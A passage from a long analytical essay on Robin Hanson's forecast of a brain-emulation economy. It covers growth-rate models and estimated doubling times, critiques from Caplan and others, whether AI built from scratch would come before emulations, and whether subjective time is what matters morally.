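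A ten-month era would last roughly a thousand years for a society of kilo-ems, which run at a thousand times human speed, but not for almost everyone else alive at the time. The typical speed is partly an economic choice, since the hardware for one kilo-em could instead run a thousand ems at human speed, with about as much experience in total. If employers preferred the thousand slower ems, the era would last ten months for the ems too.

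## How fast an emulation economy would grow

An em economy would grow quickly because it could make more workers. The speed at which those workers thought would matter much less, since faster ems cost proportionally more to run. Hanson's forecast that the economy would double every month depends on factories making workers as quickly as they make machines.

### Workers from factories

Hanson's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) explains the pace of growth in each era by what was hardest to get more of. Foragers could have more children, but they struggled to find new sources of food. Farmers could add people and most kinds of equipment, but good land was scarce. Industrial economies have enough land and machines, but a skilled worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, so growth today comes mostly from innovation.

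In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson estimates that factories can usually double physical capital in anything from a few weeks to a few months. With ems, the workforce could grow just as fast. Economists describe such an economy with an "AK model", named after its formula:

output per year = A × K

K is the stock of capital, which now includes the workers, and A is the yearly output per unit of capital. Doubling K doubles output, so growth never slows for lack of workers. If owners reinvest everything, the doubling time depends only on how quickly capital pays for itself. For the economy to double every month, computers, power stations and factories would have to earn back their cost in about six weeks on average.

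Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* reports that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that the AK model depends on output exactly doubling when capital doubles. If output rises by slightly less, growth eventually slows.

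Diminishing returns to capital are a serious problem for forecasts of endless explosive growth, but the em era may need only ten doublings. If each doubling of capital raised output by 93% instead of 100%, then after ten such doublings the economy would still be growing at about 70% of its original rate.

Adding researchers or making them faster would increase innovation less than proportionally. Hanson points out in *Researcher returns diminish* that most innovation doesn't come from formal research. In some measured cases, progress has risen roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so such a field would need a hundred times as many to advance ten times as fast. Hanson thinks doubling researchers' speed would also produce far less than double the useful innovation.

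### Hanson's growth model

Hanson worked out a more cautious version of the argument in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which dates from 1998. It starts from a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, for example, 10% more labour raises output by about 2.5%.

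Hanson's main change is to let L include machine workers as well as humans. As long as computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, and wages rise with output per person. Once machine workers earn more than they cost, investors keep building them, and wages start to fall along with the price of computers.

The steady growth rate is then:

growth of output = (growth of technology + α × growth of human population + γ × rate of fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

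Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. The equation then gives growth of 4.3% a year, so the economy doubles every 16 years. When machines take over the work, labour's 0.25 passes from humans to computers, so α drops to zero and γ rises to 0.27. Growth increases to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

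A doubling time of eighteen months is still much longer than one month. When Hanson raises all three exponents by a fifth, and lowers technological progress so that growth before machine workers stays the same, the doubling time falls to less than six months. The table shows this result, the original one, and three more cases calculated from the same equation.

| Extra output from doubling every input | Computer prices halve | Doubling time with machine workers |
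|---|---|---|
| 71% | every 2 years | 18 months |
| 90% | every 2 years | under 6 months |
| 98% | every 2 years | 1 month |
| 71% | every 4 years | 2.8 years |
| 71% | never | 16 years |

A monthly doubling therefore requires almost no diminishing returns and computers that keep getting cheaper. If computer prices stopped falling, an economy full of machine workers would eventually double every 16 years, about as slowly as before. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips still roughly doubles every two years, according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note about robot factories. But Hanson expects hardware to improve more slowly in the coming decades than in the past.

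Hanson calls the 18-month result conservative, because the model assumes diminishing returns and technology that improves no faster when the economy grows faster. But the model also assumes that new capital appears instantly and never wears out, which overstates growth. This matters little when the economy takes 16 years to double, but a lot when it doubles in less time than it takes to build a factory.

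Hanson also tries a version in which technology improves with experience. The doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months when the exponent on human labour drops from 0.25 to 0.241, and at 0.24 steady growth becomes impossible. The result is so sensitive to this exponent that the model is not much use for forecasting.

### A printer that prints half of itself

Hanson needed a single number for the book and chose one month. In the passages Econlib (2016) quotes, he gives two reasons, one from engineering and one from history.

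The engineering estimate starts with a 3D printer that can make about half its own components in three days. The printer could copy itself in a week if the other half took equally long, or in about five weeks if it took ten times as long. Hanson concludes that today's manufacturing could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months.

But a printer's other half includes the parts that are hardest to make, such as motors and chips. Those come from specialised factories, which depend on other factories, mines and power stations. The whole network has to double, and the printer's speed is a poor guide to how fast the slowest part can do so. Chips matter even more to ems than they do to us. In a comment at Econlib, Hanson puts computers first in his list of what an em economy would mostly produce, followed by energy, cooling, structure and communication.

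*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, puts the effective replication time of a printer at one to three months, and that of a typical industrial park or machine shop at months to a year. An industrial park is closer to what an em economy would need to copy, though the park too buys many of its supplies from outside.

### Two jumps in two million years

Hanson made the historical estimate in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) by fitting growth curves to two million years of world output. Output doubled about every 225,000 years when people were foragers and every 910 years when they were farmers. It now doubles about every 15 years. The farming economy therefore grew about 247 times faster than the foraging economy, and the industrial economy about 61 times faster than the farming economy. If the next increase in growth rate were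 as large as one of these, the economy would double every three weeks (15 years ÷ 247) or three months (15 years ÷ 61).

Hanson's published range is faster than that. The book and his IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, both give a doubling time of one week to one month. In the article, Hanson starts from a 15-year doubling time and assumes growth speeds up 60- to 250-fold, but those numbers give three weeks to three months.

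The faster range probably comes from the fit that Hanson preferred in 1998. In that fit, the industrial era's true doubling time is 6.3 years, and the economy looks slower only because it is still partway through a long transition. From that figure, Hanson estimated that the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the next era.

The preferred fit has not predicted growth well since. It implies that the world economy should have been growing by about 5.5% a year in 2020, fast enough to double in less than 13 years, but world output took 19 years to double after 2000 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). Hanson also tested the fit using only data from before 1900. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold.

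Hanson's other fit predicted 35-fold growth in the same test. It divides the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps, with a period in between when output doubled every 58 years. The second jump was only about fourfold, and if the next one is that small, the economy will double every four years. This fit allows doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years. The two fits have the same number of adjustable parameters and match the historical data almost equally well, so we cannot tell from the data whether to expect doubling times of weeks or years.

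Even if the three-week and three-month figures are right, two past jumps are a tiny sample. If the sizes of all such jumps come from the same distribution, whatever it is, the next one has only a one-in-three chance of falling between the previous two, and a one-in-three chance of being smaller than both. There may also be no next jump. An early version of the method, which Hanson cites in the growth-model paper, predicted that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which has not happened.

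The ancient data is also sparse. Economic historians estimate prehistoric output from population, assuming that most people lived near subsistence. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson uses just two population estimates, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The forager doubling time is an average over this whole period, and nobody knows whether growth was steady within it. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson concedes that the data on the forager and early farming eras is "pretty poor".

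Roodman fits similar data without separate eras. In this model, the growth rate rises by about 46% each time the economy doubles in size, and random shocks speed growth up or slow it down. The farming and industrial revolutions are small fluctuations along a single accelerating curve. The median projection reaches infinite output in 2047. Roodman does not expect that to happen, but takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

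The smooth curve also has no sudden jump to a monthly doubling. The economy would have to become roughly 20,000 times larger for its doubling time to fall from 19 years to one month. History gives some reason to think growth could speed up greatly again, but it is weak evidence for any particular doubling time.

### Caplan's bottlenecks

In his Econlib critique, George Mason University economist Bryan Caplan considers the monthly doubling the craziest claim in the book. He finds some superficial appeal in the printer argument, but argues that an economy contains hundreds of bottlenecks and that zoning rules alone might prevent such fast growth. Ems could start in whichever country welcomed them most, but even the friendliest governments regulate heavily, especially when a technology threatens people in power. Natural resources and good locations are also limited. If ems turned out to be bad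 at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed.

Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. At 6% a year instead of 3%, the economy would double about every 12 years. *Hanson's Predictions*, another of Caplan's responses, accepts some of Hanson's reasons for expecting faster growth, including that productive teams of ems could copy themselves and quickly drive out weaker competitors. But Caplan thinks these effects would add only a few percentage points to annual growth.

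Hanson replies that the same argument would have ruled out farming and industry. He says that obstacles probably delayed both until people overcame them, and that a city or nation that overcame the obstacles to ems might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answers in a later Econlib post that doubling the economy every month would mean overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, because bigger and faster changes run into more of them. He considers one in a million a generous estimate of the chance of monthly doubling even if ems arrive, and predicts that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree.

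The two past jumps are a good reason to reject odds as low as one in a million. But they also support part of Caplan's case, since the farming revolution took a few millennia and the industrial revolution a few centuries, while Hanson expects the next transition to take about five years. Elias Hakansson, a commenter at Econlib, argues that ems would also conduct their politics and organise their work about a thousand times faster. That would speed up decisions ems make for themselves, but not those of a human planning board or parliament, and humans would begin the era owning the land and writing the laws.

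In the same comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for arguing that advanced AI could destroy humanity, replied to Caplan's further claim that the economy will never double even in a year. He asked which part of the infrastructure no amount of technological progress could double in a year, given the possibility of molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. This is a strong reply to "never", but it applies less to the first years of an em economy, which would have to start with existing factories.

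A more technical version of Caplan's argument concerns bottlenecks, which economists call weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) describes a paper by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which weak links limit AI's effect to about 4% more output by 2040. In their model, a growth explosion might become detectable sometime after 2100.

The disagreement is largely about how well plentiful inputs can make up for scarce ones. Suppose ems can do 95% of the work in an economy and nobody can speed up the other 5%. If every product needs a fixed amount of that 5%, even moving everyone into it would raise output only twentyfold, or a little over four doublings. Hanson's formula allows more growth because more of one input can always compensate for less of another. In his calculation, if human-only jobs keep a fifth of labour's original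 weight, the doubling time lengthens only from 18 months to 27.

Weak links are probably less of a problem for ems than for other kinds of AI, because a good emulation can do whatever mental work its human original could. The remaining bottlenecks would be mostly physical and legal. One physical bottleneck is energy. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, and Forethought puts the sunlight reaching the Earth at 2 × 10^17 watts. If energy use grew in proportion to output, ten doublings of output would require about a tenth of that sunlight, and twenty would require about 100 times the total. Hanson says ems would have enormous room to grow before raw materials and land ran out. That may be true for ten doublings, but twenty would require much more efficient machines or another source of energy.

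### How quickly factories could copy themselves

Forethought estimates how fast robot factories could multiply if AI directed everything, no human labour were needed, and the robots and other machines were no better than today's. The estimate applies fairly well to ems, who could also plan the work and control the robots.

Forethought's preferred method compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing produces about 48 cents of value a year for every dollar of physical capital, so if all of that value went into new capital, the existing capital would pay for itself in about two years. To double every month, capital would have to pay for itself about 17 times faster. Forethought thinks much better planning and management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. After allowing for the time it takes to build complex factories, it settles on a doubling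 time of about a year or less.

A second calculation starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it worked day and night and matched the best human workers, it could do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But that price is based on using existing factories. To keep doubling, the robots would have to build new ones, which now takes one to two years. Forethought therefore raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, then lowers it to about one because robots would no longer need human engineers and managers to design and organise their production.

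Forethought presents these numbers as rough estimates. It concludes in one place that the first doublings would take about a year, and in another that they would take a few years. It notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* shows why short doubling times for new products can mislead. Production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, but from such a small base that it reached only about 16,000 in 2025. In the more established robotic arm industry, production doubles every eight years. Epoch AI assumes that humans still run the factories, so its figures are a starting point for Forethought's scenario and do not contradict it.

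Growth could then speed up as factories learned to make robots more cheaply. Based on other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, as in the economy as a whole, and the first doubling takes a year, then ten doublings take about five and a half years, and the tenth takes six weeks. The ten doublings take two years with the fastest learning in Forethought's range and seven and a half with the slowest. An era of ten doublings might therefore be nearly over before the economy was doubling every month.

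Forethought's final stage is nanotechnology. Smaller things can copy themselves faster. In good conditions, a fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks. Forethought takes this as evidence that very advanced machines could double in days or weeks. The animals do show that complicated things can multiply that fast, but they grow from food made by other organisms and don't need to build chip factories. A LessWrong commenter on *The industrial explosion* also argues that a solar-powered factory needs energy to copy itself, and that Forethought may be too optimistic about the shortest possible doubling time.

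A doubling time of six months to three years fits this evidence best for the first years of an em economy. Existing factories take about two years to produce their own value. Better management could shorten that, while construction delays and scarce supplies could lengthen it. Hanson's formal model gives similar figures with both the original and the higher exponents. A month is possible, because ems are probably decades away and manufacturing could improve a lot before they arrive, but it is better treated as the fast end of the range than as typical. Doubling times of days or weeks would need something like nanotechnology.

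Caplan's 12 years would be likely if laws or shortages kept ems out of most of the economy, but then ems would not be doing most of the world's work and the emulation era would not have begun. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan has since offered a bet that covers part of the remaining disagreement. He admits to probably losing an earlier bet about AI, but is willing to bet that world output will not grow by 30% in any year before 2043. Growth of 30% a year would double the economy in a little over two and a half years. That is much slower than Hanson's month, but still fast enough for ten doublings within one human working life, and the slower pace would not shorten the era for the ems.

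## How soon AI built from scratch would end the era

Slower growth leaves the era's subjective length unchanged only if the number of doublings stays the same. The estimates so far have mostly assumed ten doublings. Hanson bases this number on how long AI built from scratch would take to reach human level. He also has a rougher argument from history that the era would last a year or two, and that argument doesn't depend on AI.

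### Counting doublings in past eras

In the talk, Hanson extends the pattern of earlier growth eras. After a transition of ten years or less, the economy doubles every month for "a year or two", and then something else happens. The foraging and farming economies each doubled a similar number of times before a faster way of growing replaced them, so the next era might also end after about that many doublings.

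By the doubling times he fitted to the past, the foraging era lasted about nine doublings and the farming era about seven, if farming began around 5000 BC and its era ended around 1750. Seven to nine monthly doublings would take seven to nine months, slightly less than a year or two. If each doubling took two months, they would take 14 to 18 months, so the figures agree about as well as can be expected from rough estimates.

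The number of doublings depends heavily on the date chosen for the start of an era. Starting the farming era at 10,000 BC would raise its count from seven to thirteen. The pattern is also based on only two completed eras, and it doesn't explain why an era should end after a certain number of doublings, though Hanson's other argument does include a cause.

### The ladder to human-level AI

Hanson asked AI researchers with at least twenty years in the field how much of the distance to human-level abilities it had covered in that time. They typically said 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Hanson takes three centuries as typical, which is twenty doublings for an economy that doubles every 15 years. If ems arrive when AI is halfway to human level, ten doublings remain.

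The same calculation works for other dates:

doublings left = (years until human-level de novo AI at past rates − years until ems) ÷ 15

If ems took the full century that Hanson allows to arrive, about seven doublings would remain if de novo AI were two centuries away, 13 if it were three, and 20 if it were four. Ten doublings is therefore a reasonable choice given his inputs. But if de novo AI arrives before ems, the result is negative and there is no em era.

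The count holds only if AI keeps its pace relative to other fields. Hanson argues that if ems were smarter than most people, this would help every field, not just AI, even if it helped innovation more than ordinary production.

Ems might also help AI research in particular, because researchers could inspect an em's brain circuits in detail and experiment with variations. Hanson doubts they would learn much this way, since programmers find it hard to learn from other people's tangled code. He doubts the effect would double AI's relative speed, but if it did, five doublings would remain instead of ten.

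Two other effects would lengthen the era. Hanson expects computer hardware, which has driven much of AI's progress, to improve more slowly relative to other technologies than it did in the past. The em economy would also grow partly by making more ems, which would not bring de novo AI closer, and that is how he gets from ten doublings to twenty.

These factors of two are guesses, and they roughly cancel. They matter less than the assumption they rest on, which is that human-level intelligence is hard enough to understand that ems would live through many subjective centuries before anyone built AI from scratch. A 2016 review on the Bayesian Investor blog lists this among the most uncertain assumptions in Hanson's book.

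### A million researchers at a million times human speed

One objection is that a million copies of top researchers, running at a million times human speed, would build AI from scratch almost at once. If each copy is 100 times better than an average researcher, and only about a thousand people have worked on AI at any one time, the copies would put in a hundred billion times as much effort per year as people have. If progress rises in proportion to effort, research that would take three centuries at the old rate would take them a tenth of a second.

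The simplest of Hanson's four replies is about cost. Because cost rises with speed, the project would cost as much as a trillion human-speed ems. If the em economy started with enough hardware for ten billion ems, a little more than the number of humans alive today, and spent a tenth of its resources on AI research, it would have to double about ten times before it could afford the project. That many doublings would take up Hanson's whole era.

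Finishing in a tenth of a second would cost too much, but a much cheaper project would take only a few hours. A million researchers of average quality, running at a thousand times human speed, would cost as much as a billion human-speed ems, or a tenth of the economy at the start. If progress is still proportional to effort, they would finish three centuries of work in under three hours.

Hanson also argues that whoever can hire a million fast AI researchers can hire as many in other fields. If every field sped up equally, the economy would double just as many times before AI reached human level. Fields that depend on slow physical processes would lag, but he thinks most could compensate by spending more.

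This reply conflicts with his account of em growth, in which much of the growth comes from factories making more hardware and more ems, and factories take time to build. An AI researcher needs computers but doesn't need to wait for a new mine or power station, so AI could advance faster than the economy grows. AI research also has a physical limit, because researchers test ideas by training models. An em at a thousand times human speed would wait 83 subjective years for a training run that took a calendar month. Faster researchers could plan better and run smaller experiments, but their speed alone would not make the chips run faster.

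Weak links give another reason to separate AI progress from economic growth. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones thinks growth might exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes almost all the weak links (*AI与我们的经济未来*, 2026, a Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*). Even at 5%, the economy would take 14 years to double, so AI could become very capable before the economy doubled once. An em economy would have fewer weak links.

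Hanson is probably right about the quality of researchers. Some people publish far more than others, but young copies of them working on a different subject might not have. An em's owner could wait to copy a researcher until they had succeeded at a problem, which would remove some of the guesswork but not the luck in the original success. Either way, it makes little difference, because without the hundredfold advantage in quality, the million researchers take ten seconds instead of a tenth of a second.

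### How quickly research returns diminish

The argument then depends mostly on diminishing returns. Hanson points out that advances in one field often depend on advances in others. He also says that if progress were proportional to the number of researchers, countries that spend more on research should grow much faster, and there isn't much sign that they do. This comparison is weak evidence, since a country can use discoveries that another country paid for.

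Even if progress rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, as in the cases Hanson cites, a hundred billion times as many researchers would make progress about 316,000 times as fast. At that rate, three centuries of research would take a little over eight hours, which is almost exactly what the objectors predicted.

The square root may also be the wrong rule for AI. In his 2016 *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander checked the study that the book cites for diminishing returns, which compared crop productivity with government spending on farm research. He points out that private research money usually has a much larger effect than public money, and that the study has nothing to do with computing.

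More recent evidence from software suggests that returns can diminish faster than a square-root rule implies. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not keep pace with coding activity either. Under a square-root rule, 180% more activity would have produced 67% more releases, so the 30% increase is closer to a fourth root.

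The table shows how long three centuries of AI progress would take under each rule. The smaller project in the last column has researchers of average quality and spends 1% of the starting em economy, enough to run a hundred million ems at human speed.

| How progress rises with effort | The objectors' project | A project with 1% of the starting economy |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | a tenth of a second | 26 hours |
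| Square root | 8 hours | 11 months |
| Fourth root | 6 months | 17 years |

Ems would have only half the distance left to cover, and the smaller project would grow along with the economy. With both changes and an economy that doubles monthly, the era would last about three months (three doublings) under the square-root rule and about 17 months (17 doublings) under the fourth-root rule. Ems running at a thousand times human speed would experience roughly 260 or 1,400 years. Hanson's ten doublings lie between the two results.

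I don't put much weight on the longer figure. Coding is only one part of research, and today's programmers hand their work to human reviewers and customers who have not sped up. In an em company, the reviewers would be ems too. On the other hand, the objectors' starting number of a thousand AI researchers is probably too low. If it were 100,000, the square-root rule would give about nine doublings instead of three.

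Hanson's scenario fits 150 years of AI progress into ten months, a 180-fold speedup. Some people who expect AI to speed up research dramatically still expect a much smaller speedup than this. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade, a tenfold speedup. If ems came first and sped up AI research only tenfold, AI built from scratch would take another 15 calendar years.

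So Hanson can defend an era of several doublings, provided ems arrive when AI still needs a century or more of ordinary progress.

### Which technology comes first

Hanson's evidence for that condition was thin even in 2016. Alexander notes that Hanson preferred his own informal conversations to published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years, sooner than Hanson expected ems. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson had not asked any neuroscientists when brain scanning and simulation would be ready, and relied instead on a few futurists enthusiastic about the idea.

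Slate Star Codex also gives a historical argument that AI built from scratch would come before brain emulations. People have usually found their own way to do a job before they understood how biology does it. Engineers built cars without copying muscle, and the Wright brothers' first aeroplane did not flap its wings. Attempts to copy even a simple nervous system had gone badly, and OpenWorm, the leading project to simulate a nematode, was reluctant to claim that its simulation much resembled a real worm.

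The years from 2016 to 2026 provide a test of Hanson's estimates. The world economy grew by about a third in that time, less than half a doubling. If human-level AI was twenty doublings away and AI progress kept pace with the economy, AI should have covered about 2% of the distance. At the rate researchers reported to Hanson, it should have covered 2.5 to 5%.

By any ordinary measure, AI has come much more than a twentieth of the way to human ability. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. It has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

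The mismatch also casts doubt on measuring the distance in doublings. Hanson did so because he expected AI and the rest of the economy to advance together, and for ten years they haven't. AI may slow down later, but there is no longer much reason to treat 15 years of economic growth as a fixed amount of AI progress.

Forecasters who follow AI closely have had to revise their expectations within months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, he tried newer agents and said he had never felt so far behind. Ajeya Cotra of METR published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. About a month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

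METR's tests may understate what AI can do on some work. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI can handle software tasks about 20 times longer than METR's figures suggest if the results are easy to check. The author had expected a factor of four. But AI does worse on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies than on METR's tasks. Human-level performance in every job is harder than the most impressive results suggest, because many jobs involve work that is hard to check.

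For that reason, a date for automated programming is not a date for the end of human or em labour. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved the median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI good enough at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, even though self-improving AI deserves to be taken seriously.

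If Narayanan is right, human-level AI could be further off than the forecasts for programming imply, but it would have to be much further off for ems to come first. The Allen Institute's guess for a human brain simulation is a few decades, and even a complete simulation might not preserve a person's memories and skills. If ems are 30 years away, AI has to stay below human level until then for the era to begin. Human-level AI has to be 45 years away at the ordinary pace for even one doubling to remain when ems arrive.

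The estimate would also fail if ems arrived early. Suppose the first em started work tomorrow, and human-level de novo AI were ten years away at the ordinary pace. By Hanson's formula, only two-thirds of a doubling would remain before that AI arrived. If each doubling lasts one century-long career, that is 67 subjective years.

AI might speed up emulation research, for instance by tracing neurons through brain images. Scientists would still have to preserve the tissue, slice or expand it, stain it and image it, and they would want to test the whole method on animals before trying it on a person. Even with excellent AI help, this would probably take a year or more. An AI that could do the rest of the work would also be a strong competitor to any resulting em, so AI help does little to restore Hanson's order of ems before AI.

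### Hanson's later statements

Hanson has not publicly abandoned his forecast. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated answer to a magazine's questions, he gives 2150 as a median date for human-level AI. He was "pretty sure" it would not arrive within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. He wrote this when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, so he was not responding to the progress of 2026.

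He gave two reasons. First, impressive demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950, and one wave of them had persuaded him to leave graduate school in the 1980s for AI research, wrongly expecting a breakthrough. Second, the world's spending on AI was tiny compared with its spending on human labour, and that share was rising slowly. He proposed watching the share and said he would start to worry about displacement once it was high.

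How much employers spend on AI rather than people is a useful measure of how much work AI has taken over, and they still spend far more on people. But this measure is a poor predictor of what AI will soon be able to do, because companies take time to change how they work and competition can make very capable software cheap. If ems were as cheap as Hanson expects, they too would earn little per hour while replacing nearly all human workers.

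AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) shows why Hanson expected AI to develop slowly. He suggests that even an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things robustly in complicated surroundings. If human intelligence is like that, engineers have to build many separate tools, and no single discovery helps much. Language models have weakened this argument, because one general training method has given them skills in programming, mathematics, translation and much else. The argument still has some force for physical work, where a machine has to cope with surroundings that nobody has described in text.

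His later dates vary. The contents list for his interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution includes a segment on reaching full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years and another on a pause in innovation lasting several centuries. A long pause would delay ems as well as AI, so it would not by itself make ems arrive first.

In a 2026 comment thread on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, a reader says Hanson seems to have changed his mind about human-level AI, which he used to place decades or centuries away. A reply that appears to be Hanson's reads only, "I said nothing about timescales here." Another reader asks whether he still expects full replacement of human intellect to take until the next century, but the question isn't settled in the thread.

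Hanson was never very confident that ems would come first. In the magazine answer, he calls emulations only "a bit more likely" than language-model AI to reach human level first. Alexander quotes a similar caution from the book, in which Hanson expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% overall. Both figures are minimums, but they suggest he gave those assumptions roughly a one-in-three chance. Given what AI can do now, the chance that ems come first looks much lower.

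### If de novo AI arrives first

In that case no doublings remain, and the emulation era does not happen in the form Hanson described. Ems might still arrive later and hold some jobs for which people want a particular person, but they would not do most of the world's work.

Hanson expects the economy to double every few months or faster once human-level AI is as cheap as human workers, whether or not that AI is an emulation. In *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Cole (2026) reports a warning from the economist Anton Korinek that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. The next growth mode in Hanson's historical series could therefore begin without ems and last a year or two. His reasoning about factories would still apply to it.

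*Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, proposes a way to recognise such a change: financial assets that pay workers if, for example, the share of people in the labour force falls from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. Investors who think this unlikely would take the other side. The market price would give a running estimate of the chance of mass displacement by a certain date, but it wouldn't distinguish ems from de novo AI, because the contract would pay out in either case.

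Ems could still come first if AI progress stalled for decades, or if governments stopped work on AI built from scratch but allowed brain emulation to continue. A commenter on Overcoming Bias thinks such a pause has no chance because AI research is too widely distributed, accessible and valuable. Others in the thread disagree about whether nuclear power shows that societies can block a technology indefinitely. To favour ems, a pause would have to be worldwide and last until the first ems were ready, which would probably take decades. For a ten-month em era, the pause would then have to last only ten more months, but ems running at a thousand times human speed would have more than 800 subjective years to break it.

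## Whether subjective time is what counts morally

Suppose an emulation era happens and a typical em lives through eight centuries in ten calendar months. According to step 5 of the argument, how much that stretch of life matters depends on the eight centuries, not the ten months. Many people find this obvious, but the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Noûs, November 2025) that nobody has given a good reason to believe it.

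Both sides take for granted that an em can feel pleasure and pain.

### The principle of subjective rate of time

The usual statement of the view comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's 2014 chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. They imagine an em running a thousand times faster than the brain it came from, so that one second for a human is about 17 minutes for the em. While a dropped coffee mug falls, the em finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails.

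Suppose a court sentences an em running at 1,000 times human speed to four years in prison. Four calendar years would be 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would pass in about a day and a half. Or if a fast AI and a human are both in pain, should a rescuer help the AI first because it suffers for longer during each second of delay?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time: when the length of an experience matters in its own right, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They say they are formulating the principle, not arguing for it. They think ordinary ethics gives little guidance because all human minds run at nearly the same speed, so the question has never come up.

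The pain example fits the principle well, since pain is worse the longer it lasts. Prison is more complicated because it has more than one purpose. It is partly meant to punish the prisoner, and the prisoner's own time seems the right measure for that. But it also protects the public, and for humans the length of that protection is measured in calendar time. A judge could accept the principle and still hesitate to release a dangerous em after a day and a half.

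The same chapter defends a better-known principle, that a mind's material makes no moral difference if its abilities and experiences are the same. Under that principle, an em's pain would count as much as a human's, but the principle doesn't settle whether a calendar hour of a kilo-em's pain counts as one hour or as a thousand.

*Desire, time and ethical weight* (Bostrom, 2006) had already applied subjective time to desires. We want more than we can have, so we need some way to decide which desires matter most. Bostrom gives more weight to desires that last longer in subjective time, and none to desires that a person has only while unconscious. This is harder to accept than the principle about pain. Suppose a human and a kilo-em have both wanted the same polluted river cleaned up for a year, and want it equally strongly. On Bostrom's measure, the kilo-em's desire has lasted a thousand years,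 so it deserves far more weight than the human's.

In a 2021 paper on digital minds, Carl Shulman and Bostrom argue, as Mogensen describes it, that such minds could have a superhuman capacity for welfare and could account for the vast majority of all future well-being. One of their several reasons is that digital minds could run faster than human brains, but this supports their conclusion only if subjective time is what counts morally.

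### One life at several speeds

The main argument for subjective time is a thought experiment, which Mogensen sets out in detail before attacking it. Tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. People then use the recordings to simulate her whole life on a computer several times, at different speeds. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades.

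Every run of Simone goes through the same steps, so if a computer can be conscious, every run should produce the same experiences in the same order. No copy of her can tell how fast her run is going. So each copy's life seems equally good for her, at least as far as its goodness depends on how it feels. The runs differ enormously in clock time, so clock time cannot be what matters.

Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) generalizes this thought into a rule that two experiences are equally good or bad in themselves if they are exactly alike for the people having them. Under this rule, five minutes of pain at an ordinary pace would be just as bad as ten minutes during which time seems to pass twice as fast.

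Not everyone shares this intuition. *The Value of Time* (2015), another blog post, imagines God offering an unborn person a choice between two universes. The person's life would go identically in both, but in one everything would happen a trillion times faster, so an 80-year life would be over in about 2.5 milliseconds. The author doubts that a difference nobody could detect would make the fast life worse, but also feels that such a short life is a bad one.

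In the post's torture example, a person can choose between an hour of torture and one second of it with their mind sped up so that the second seems like an hour. They might reasonably choose the one second to get it over with. The author suspects that these reactions depend on how we picture time. If time really passes, it makes sense to want to get past pain quickly. If past and future events are as real as present ones, just as events in distant places are, hurrying through pain does not make it any less real.

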